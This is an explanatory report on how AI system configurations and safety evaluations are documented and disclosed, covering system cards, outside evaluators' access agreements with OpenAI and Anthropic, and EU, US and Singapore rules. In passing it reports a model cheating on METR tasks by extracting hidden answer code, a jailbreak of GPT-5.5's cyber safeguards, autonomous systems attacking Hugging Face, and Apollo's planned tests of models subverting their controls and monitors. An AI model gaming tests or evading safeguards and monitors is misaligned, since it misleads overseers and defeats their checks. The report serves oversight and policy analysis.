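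Developers often save space by referring to earlier cards, which can make the configuration harder to reconstruct. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as those in two previous cards. A reader has to open all three documents and still doesn't learn which measures changed. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists at least four further cards, addenda and updates for GPT-6 models, including one that covers GPT-6.1 Terra as an addition to the GPT-6 Astra card.

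Google divides its documentation by model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index has separate entries for text, audio and image models, and for ShieldGemma, a family of models for filtering content. It has no entry for the Gemini app, where a user may encounter several models at once. The index gives one date per card, either of publication or of the latest update, so it doesn't show how often a card has changed.

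Developers can keep a document short and still include the configuration. OpenAI published a seven-point safety overview alongside the full GPT-6 Astra card, so casual readers can get the main findings and specialists can get the detail. SecureBio listed the variants it had tested in one sentence. Columns for the snapshot, reasoning setting and active safeguards would add a few words to each row of a results table.

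Security is a stronger reason to withhold the exact phrases that trigger a filter than to withhold whether the filter was on during a test. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that OpenAI switched off its classifiers during a jailbreak test, but a customer who plans to use the model without those classifiers needs to know that.

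## What do access agreements let outside evaluators see and publish?

Developers can privately tell evaluators facts that never appear in a system card. An access agreement, usually a contract with a confidentiality clause, can grant three separate rights: to query a particular configuration, to learn how the developer built it, and to publish the findings. Announcements often use "access" for all three, although an agreement can grant one broadly and restrict another.

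Product B has a permissive model behind good filters. An evaluator who is allowed to query B with the filters off can measure how often the model complies with harmful requests, even if nobody explains the filters. An evaluator who is only allowed to read about the filters knows that the model's own caution is untested but can't test it. If neither evaluator is allowed to publish, a customer whose account bypasses the filters learns nothing from their work.

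When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts broke the model's cyber safeguards with a jailbreak. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final launch configuration because it wasn't given the right version to query. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that this configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's own attack tests. The jailbreak the institute published therefore applied to safeguards that OpenAI had since changed, and the evidence about the released safeguards came from OpenAI.

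### Reading the model's reasoning

OpenAI has let METR and Apollo Research read models' reasoning in safety tests since GPT-5. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) could query the final snapshot and a "railfree" variant, presumably one with safeguards removed, and see the raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR therefore knew a good deal about the snapshot and the harness, but nothing on its list of materials specifically concerned the public product's filters or system prompt. Those matter less for the capability claim METR was testing.

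METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is how long a software task would take a person if the model completes tasks of that length half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three reliable. An evaluator who saw only pass marks would probably have got the highest figure.

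OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. The two organisations had an informal understanding that this review would check for confidential information, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

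### METR's work inside Anthropic

METR's access to Anthropic grew over about a year. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For its review of the February 2026 report, METR read a version that included five passages left out of the public one. It also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

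In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic reasoned that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators could see the private evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and office space, and could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that the company could not veto METR's conclusions. Both accounts can be right, since a company that cannot block a conclusion may still be able to redact the evidence for it.

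METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the working conditions. From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

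Most of that period came before the October announcement, so the assessment only partly tests what employee-like access can achieve. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It based this partly on Anthropic's version of a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

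When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, or Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. If a weaker harness lowered the early scores, a later switch to a better one would look like faster progress. To rule this out, a reader would need the harness and settings behind each point on the curve.

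### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reports that it freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

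METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says the table and notes elsewhere in its report describe every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. This was a marked change from METR's earlier work.

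Readers of the November assessment can still check how far the benchmark estimate depends on METR's choices, and see from the table which kinds of evidence they are taking on trust. The hidden evidence might not settle the question. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it.

Readers can also compare METR's conclusions with Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators,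 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been literally correct, but only someone with the private report could see how close the estimate was to two.

In its companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's redaction rights did not prevent METR from publishing that disagreement.

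The right to disclose redactions matters a great deal to readers. Suppose half of all products have a serious flaw, and an evaluator reports a flaw in 80% of the flawed products and, by mistake, in 10% of the sound ones. If the evaluator reports no flaw, the chance that the product has one is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) = 18%.

Now suppose the developer can block unfavourable conclusions in secret and does so half the time, leaving a report that mentions no flaw. The chance that such a product is flawed rises to

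0.6 / (0.6 + 0.95) = 39%.

If the evaluator can disclose that the developer removed something important, readers can tell which reports were censored, and the 18% applies again to the rest. METR had the right to disclose this in its Anthropic assessment but relied on an informal understanding for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Pressure to give outside evaluators access inside companies grew after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, it matters whether a company's monitors cover every place the model runs. Apollo calls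 for evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the access on offer includes snapshots, source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with engineers. Each evaluator receives only what OpenAI considers necessary for that evaluator's assessment.

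Transluce's terms are the most fully documented. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work by Transluce on OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model games its scoring instead of doing its task). Transluce's staff can query a handful of models, read their raw reasoning, run some of Transluce's own tests and study many records of earlier runs. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

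OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing any result about a model that OpenAI uses only internally, and the pilot includes at least one such model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in an internal model, the public would not see that result, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would, because it receives the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce's announcement does not specify whether Transluce can publish such a result once OpenAI releases the model.

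Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls. The work tests four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Organising an assessment around claims makes it easier to see which evidence each one needs. The claim about internal use, for instance, depends on how many records Apollo can search and whether they cover every internal tool. If Apollo checked 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no subversion, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the usual 95% limit when a sample contains no cases). Even this limit assumes that Apollo would recognise subversion, so the claim about internal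 use depends partly on the claim about detection.

Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes them as essential to the pilot.

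METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings.

The table compares these agreements with METR's two earlier ones.

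| Agreement | What the evaluator can query | What it can learn | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Final snapshot and "railfree" variant, with raw reasoning | Harness guide and answers about risk | A report approved by OpenAI |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Limited access to unreleased models | Private risk report, internal data, interviews | Its conclusions, with non-public evidence open to redaction |
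| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models and training snapshots | Training data, test results, records of training changes, flagged behaviour | Two reports, with confidential evidence open to redaction |
| METR at OpenAI | Snapshots from one training run | Records of that run and of misbehaviour in it | Findings under OpenAI's general protocols, which include a disclosure period |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models | What it needs to monitor and debug training | Findings as the work progresses |
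| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, with raw reasoning | Selected alignment tests, past records, safety case documents | Results on released models only, open to redaction |

OpenAI says that its initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use. These assessments may reveal a lot about how a model came to behave as it does. But they are unlikely to tell a business that uses ChatGPT or the API which router, filters or system prompt were in use when a published refusal rate was measured, because none of the four agreements is about that.

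### How the terms compare with the proposed minimum

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, had set out what it considered acceptable terms two months before OpenAI's announcement. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter has five conditions:

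- Evaluators should be independent of the company, keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- Companies should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and be free to speak to the company's board.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should not depend on avoiding them.
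- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

OpenAI's pilots meet some of these conditions. OpenAI chose four organisations with different specialities, Transluce accepts no payment, and the board committee gets Transluce's full findings. But the access is narrower than a senior employee's, and the redaction terms are broader than the letter's. The letter allows only time-limited redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Transluce's agreement also allows redaction of "other non-public information", and Anthropic's agreement with METR allowed redaction of any non-public information. Under terms that broad, a developer could remove a filter's version number, or the fact that the filter was switched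 off, without showing that disclosure would cause harm.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, released in September, include time for a company to fix problems before publication. This is common practice for software flaws, but the report may then describe a configuration that no longer exists. The evaluator would then need the right to test the repaired version and publish both results. The UK institute had no proper chance to do this with GPT-5.5.

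The Forum recommends its AEF-1 standard, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its pilot. Readers can use AEF-1 to learn how free an evaluator was, but they still need a description of the tested system, which OpenAI also asks evaluators to provide when they test safeguards. An agreement should therefore state in advance that the evaluator may publish the snapshot, reasoning setting, harness and active safeguards for each result. Otherwise, the developer can wait until it sees the score to decide whether to allow publication of these details.

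Another proposal ranks access by depth. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a January 2026 paper by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, responds partly to the EU code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means. The paper separates access to the model, information about the model and the time allowed for testing. It then defines three levels:

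| Level | Access to the model | Information |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive |

A description of a system's parts belongs in the information column, so an evaluator at AL1 might receive almost none. But evaluators can use a list of filters and models without having the weights. For many safety claims about a product, black-box queries combined with comprehensive information about the parts would be most useful, but no single level matches that combination. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR similarly had extensive internal documents but limited access to unreleased models. Reporting the two columns separately would describe such agreements more accurately than a single level.

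*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, grades audits by the assurance they provide, not by the access auditors get. Its four levels run from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checking that could withstand deception by the company. An auditor at the lowest level might reasonably accept a company's list of parts after some spot checks. An auditor at the highest level would have to verify independently that the list was complete and that the company was still running those parts.

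### Are embedded evaluators independent and useful?

Some critics doubt that evaluators who depend on a company's permission can hold it to account. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where auditors who have close personal relationships with the people they audit would normally have to withdraw.

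METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold and refuses payment, which is some evidence against the charge of bias. But one disagreement doesn't show how METR would act if a finding threatened to delay a major release. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. The Evaluator Forum's condition on retaliation would protect an evaluator's funding, but it wouldn't require a company to renew access after a critical report.

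Mowshowitz says Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a customer should give less weight to Goodfire's public findings as an outside check because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

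Other objections concern what evaluators can find out. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on Apollo's pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

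These limits affect what evaluators can learn about a system's parts. An engineer might mention over lunch or in Slack that a filter had been failing for a week, and the official documents might never record it. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

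*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) questions private assessments because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and because companies rarely make structured safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra argues that the field can't develop standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Commenting on Anthropic's programme, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes).

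Apollo's four claims partly answer the complaint about structure, but redactions could still prevent other researchers from checking its reasoning. METR's estimate of AI's contribution to Anthropic's progress is the kind of judgment Cotra worries about, because experts could look at the same evidence and disagree.

Many facts about a system's parts take much less judgment to establish. For example, an evaluator can confirm from the developer's records whether the biology classifier was on during a test, or which snapshot produced the responses. The evaluator could publish these facts without revealing how the classifier works. Even a developer with good reasons to redact its research methods would find it hard to justify redacting these facts.

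## What do laws and official standards require developers to document?

An access agreement covers only what the developer is willing to share. A law can require a developer to document its products and hand over the documentation, but this helps outside evaluators only if they receive it.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets separate documentation duties for general-purpose AI models and high-risk AI systems. A chat app usually isn't high-risk under the Act, so many of the parts that affect its safety score are subject to neither set of duties.

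### The file on the model

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, has had documentation duties since August 2, 2025. According to the European Commission's current *Article 53* page, the provider must keep a technical file that covers the model's training, testing and evaluation results. It must show this file to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, or to national authorities only if they request it.

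A second document goes to downstream providers, the companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. Article 53 gives outside evaluators no right to either document, and the public gets only a summary of the training content. Providers of openly licensed models don't have to prepare either document unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models.

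*Annex XI*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, lists the minimum contents of the technical file in two sections. The first applies to every model and covers details such as its architecture, size, types of input and output, and training data. The second applies only to models with systemic risk. It calls for a detailed description of the evaluation methods and results and, "where applicable", of the system architecture, explaining how "software components build or feed into each other".

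That last requirement could be read to cover the filters, routers and substitute models around the main model. The words "system architecture" support this reading, as does the section's purpose, since filters affect how much harm a model can do. The requirement could also be read to cover only the software that makes up the model itself, because Article 53 requires technical documentation "of the model". Neither the article nor the annex specifies which reading is correct, and the phrase "where applicable" leaves the first judgment to the provider.

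Downstream providers receive less information. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the model's architecture, the formats and maximum sizes of its inputs, the versions of relevant software, and how the model interacts with external software, but not test results, filters or system prompts. But Article 53 requires the document to give these providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, subject to trade secrets. A provider whose customers ask about virology could reasonably argue that an automatic block on biology questions is a limitation it needs to know about.

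### The file on a high-risk system

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires much fuller documentation for high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Its wording on software components is almost the same as Annex XI's, but it plainly refers to the whole system and is not qualified by "where applicable".

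The provider must also identify the system's version, the versions of relevant software, and every form in which it offers the system, such as a download or an API. It must explain how it used or modified models from other companies and describe relevant changes over the system's lifetime. The file must also include test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. An inspector could often use the dates and the change history to work out which parts were running during a test, but the annex doesn't require each test report to list those parts.

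This file goes to national authorities and to notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify products under EU law. Notified bodies currently deal with only one stand-alone use, biometric systems, so no outside assessor would normally read the file on a hiring tool.

The duty to keep such a file does not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. It did so through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley, the start moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

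Systems on the market by those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining a filter counts as a significant change, although retraining can make an old safeguard score useless. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form, which may contain less detail about the system's parts.

One of the postponed rules could help companies that buy models from other developers. It will require the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or other component to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A company that builds a hiring tool on another developer's model could use this rule to ask which filters the developer runs. A related duty applies when a customer turns an existing system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then share its documentation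 and known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly stated in advance that customers may not make such a change.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers of general-purpose models can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign it must show the European Commission another adequate way of complying.

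The Code's *Model Documentation Form* lists the information from Annexes XI and XII as fields and marks who receives each one. Providers give downstream companies their fields without being asked, but authorities have to request theirs and may request only the items strictly necessary for their task. The form recommends about 20 words on the model's architecture and gives "a transformer architecture" as an example, so a provider could complete that field without mentioning a modality encoder. The form has no fields for routers, safety filters, system prompts or evaluation results.

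One field could help an evaluator confirm which model they tested. It contains evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash for a downloadable model or the endpoint address for one that runs as a service. The address is weaker evidence than a hash because a provider can change the model behind it. Only authorities receive this field, so a downstream company checking another host's copy of a model would have to get the hash elsewhere.

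The Code's most useful document for interpreting a safety score is the Model Report. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the rules for it, which apply only to models with systemic risk. The chapter's chairs assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the underlying legal duties. A company that has signed the Code sends the AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the time of release. Its contents include:

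- the versions of the model on offer and how their safeguards differ
- the system prompt and the topics the model should refuse
- all safety measures, which may include input and output filters, and their limitations
- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with a comparison of scores across model versions and test settings
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation

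The company must also compare the risk with its safeguards to the risk from the fully elicited model, which is similar to testing a product with and without its filters. The random samples provide a small check on the company's account. If a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers in a test, five random samples would have a 41% chance of including at least one of those answers. The samples might not show which model wrote them, but the AI Office can ask for more.

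The drafters state in a recital that the chapter concerns models "and not AI systems". They add that companies should still consider the foreseeable system architecture and surrounding software when assessing risk, because these affect how well safeguards work. The recital gives the AI Office a reason to ask about the whole product but is less precise than a required list of parts.

The company must update the report when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Possible causes include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, and changes in how products use the model. Each update carries a date, a version number and a changelog. A retrained filter would trigger an update only if it seriously weakened the safety case, so many changes that make a safeguard score out of date might never appear in the report.

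The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Companies publish a summary "as necessary".

### What the Code gives outside evaluators

Outside evaluators don't receive the Model Report, but the Code gives some of them access to the models. After release, a company that has signed the Code must offer an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, along with the model's reasoning records if available. It must also offer the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model. The company doesn't have to provide this access if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

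An evaluator with access to both versions could measure how much the safeguards contribute. To attribute the difference to refusal training or to a filter, they would also need to know what the company removed from the second version. The rule on access after release doesn't require the company to tell them. Under the same rule, the company can't normally delay publication of evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days if they follow its disclosure procedure and meet other conditions.

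The Code also calls for independent testing before release. A company that uses no independent evaluator has to justify this in its Model Report. Evaluators should get "appropriate" access, information and time, a standard that Charnock and colleagues translated into levels AL1 to AL3. What is appropriate may reflect best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. This is loose enough that an evaluator could argue for a list of the active filters, and a company could answer that current practice is to share less.

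### A product with a second model

Suppose a company offers a chat app based on its newest model. A classifier diverts requests about dangerous biology to an older model, as in Claude Fable 5. An evaluator sends 1,000 harmful requests. The classifier diverts 900, and the older model gives harmful answers to 9 of them. The new model handles the other 100 and gives harmful answers to 20.

The app's safety score is 97.1%, but the new model scored only 80% on the requests it handled. To interpret the app's score, a reader needs to know that the older model wrote nine-tenths of the answers.

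The technical file on the new model might not reveal this, because the company can leave out the diversion if it adopts the narrow reading of "system architecture". The requirement to describe evaluation methods in detail is a stronger reason to disclose it. If the company reported 97.1% as a result for the new model without mentioning the diversion, it would struggle to call its description detailed. But it could avoid the problem by reporting only tests of the new model alone, which would make the file accurate but leave out the app that people use.

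The *Model Documentation Form* wouldn't reveal the diversion either. In its closest field, on model dependencies, the provider states whether it made the model by modifying an earlier one. A provider that didn't can correctly answer "N/A".

If the developer also diverts API requests to the second model, the document for downstream companies should probably say so, because the diversion limits what they can get from the new model. If the developer diverts requests only in its own chat app, downstream companies have little claim to be told.

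A company that has signed the Code would have to disclose the diversion in its Model Report if the new model poses systemic risk. Sending dangerous biology requests to a weaker model is a safety measure, and the company must describe all its safety measures. It can also cover both models in one report if readers couldn't understand the safeguards on one without the other. The AI Office would then know about the second model, but outside evaluators would still depend on the company to tell them.

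The duty is weaker if the company diverts questions for a reason other than safety. For example, the app might send easy questions to the older model to save money, or switch models when a user reaches a limit. This can change a safety score just as much, as the GPT-5 figures showed, but the company would have to mention it only if it was relevant to another part of the report, such as how people use the model or how the company ran its tests.

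The gap is widest when one company runs the product and others supply the models. The router in GitHub's Copilot, for example, could choose among models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each developer documents its own models, and neither has a clear duty to describe the router. Annex IV would require GitHub to describe it if Copilot were high-risk, but a general coding assistant normally isn't. From December 2027, Annex IV would require a company that used the same arrangement in a hiring tool to describe both the models and the router.

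### What the EU can demand in December 2026

The AI Office can ask for information that the standard documents leave out. Its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. Under *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (SpringLex, 2024), the Commission can request a provider's technical file and any other information it needs to check compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that providers face fines for not responding or for giving misleading answers.

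If that information isn't enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the work, according to its *Article 92* page. For these evaluations, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging of what the evaluators do, so that the provider can't study the test while it is under way.

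These powers formally apply to models, not products. But a provider may well run its filters and router on the same infrastructure as the model, in which case evaluators with access to that infrastructure could probably examine them too.

Outside evaluators generally don't see the confidential files. The appointed experts are the main exception, but they must keep what they learn confidential, so their work might inform a regulator without helping customers interpret a published score. The Commission also considers whether an expert has had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This could count against METR and Apollo Research, which have worked inside developers.

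The European Parliament and Council extended the AI Office's authority to include products. With some exceptions, the office now has sole authority over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. This would include a chat app from the company that trained the model, but not a product like Copilot that uses other companies' models. The office can order the company to give access to the system and explain it, and can appoint outside experts and auditors to help.

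An order of this kind could reveal the second model in the example. But the AI Office can use such an order only to supervise compliance with duties that the Act places on the system, and an ordinary chat app has few. Most of these duties concern transparency, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI, rather than how well the app refuses requests for dangerous biology.

A ban that took effect on December 2, 2026 depends on the safeguards of the whole system. It covers AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider may not sell a system intended for this purpose, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards. The legislators' examples include refusal training, prompt guardrails, output controls and filters.

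A provider could therefore comply by putting a good filter around a permissive model. A test of the complete product would be the right evidence, provided it included foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards.

### Rules in the United States and Singapore

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and mainly requires public disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report. The report summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much third-party evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the EU Code and SB 53, which suggests that one framework could cover much of both.

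In the chat app example, a developer might describe the diversion to the older model as a safeguard, but SB 53 does not require the developer to state which parts were active for each result. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that credited the new model alone with the 97.1% could face a legal challenge.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's approach. Its main addition is that developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, but that requirement wouldn't reveal how a developer obtained a test score.

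The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary but covers a system's parts in more detail. It recommends that organisations document the risks and internal controls for each component, including components from other companies, along with their test data, metrics and tools. It also recommends testing under conditions similar to actual use. A company that followed this guidance would record both the classifier and the older model in the example, but it could keep that record private.

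Singapore's Starter Kit for Testing LLM-based Applications for Safety and Reliability starts with testing the product. In the version that Singapore AISI adapted, evaluators access the system the way its users do, with the same filters in place. In the example, they would get 97.1% and could correctly report it as the app's score. The guide also recommends breaking down results by type of request and examining system logs to explain failures. Evaluators could detect the diversion from logs that recorded which model produced each answer, but the guide is voluntary and can't compel a developer to supply them.

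To set pass marks, the institute suggests treating some failures as unacceptable however rare they are, and comparing other results with those of earlier versions or similar products. These comparisons require knowing which parts differ. The institute acknowledges that results are hard to compare across deployments and says shared reporting standards are needed.

The last column of the table shows whether each instrument links a description of the parts to individual test results.

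| Instrument | Binding? | Parts covered | Recipient | Linked to individual results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XI | Yes, since August 2025 | The model; for systemic-risk models, system architecture "where applicable" | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Only through the description of evaluation methods |
| AI Act, Annex XII | Yes, since August 2025 | The model, its input formats and its links to other software | Downstream providers | No |
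| AI Act, Annex IV | From December 2027 or August 2028 | The whole high-risk system | National authorities and notified bodies | Partly, through dated and signed test reports |
| EU Code, *Model Documentation Form* | Voluntary | The model | Authorities on request; downstream providers for some fields | No |
| EU Code, Model Report | Voluntary | Model versions, system prompt and all safety measures | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Largely, through comparisons across versions and test settings |
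| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | The model and its risk assessments, in summary | Mainly the public | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Mainly the public | No |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Every component | The organisation itself | Partly, through records of test methods |
| Singapore's Starter Kit | Voluntary | The whole application | Testers and developers, as guidance | Partly, if testers examine logs or test parts separately |

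## Which details should go to the public, to evaluators or to regulators?

Under EU law, most details about a system's parts go to regulators, and developers largely decide what customers and outside evaluators learn. Developers have good reasons to withhold some details, but those reasons are stronger for some details than for others. For example, telling the public that a biology filter exists carries little risk, but publishing its weights would make the filter much easier to defeat.

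### What secrecy protects

Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with access to safety classifiers learn the classifiers' weaknesses and how to bypass them, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Anthropic gave a similar reason for initially hiding Fable 5's limits on AI research.

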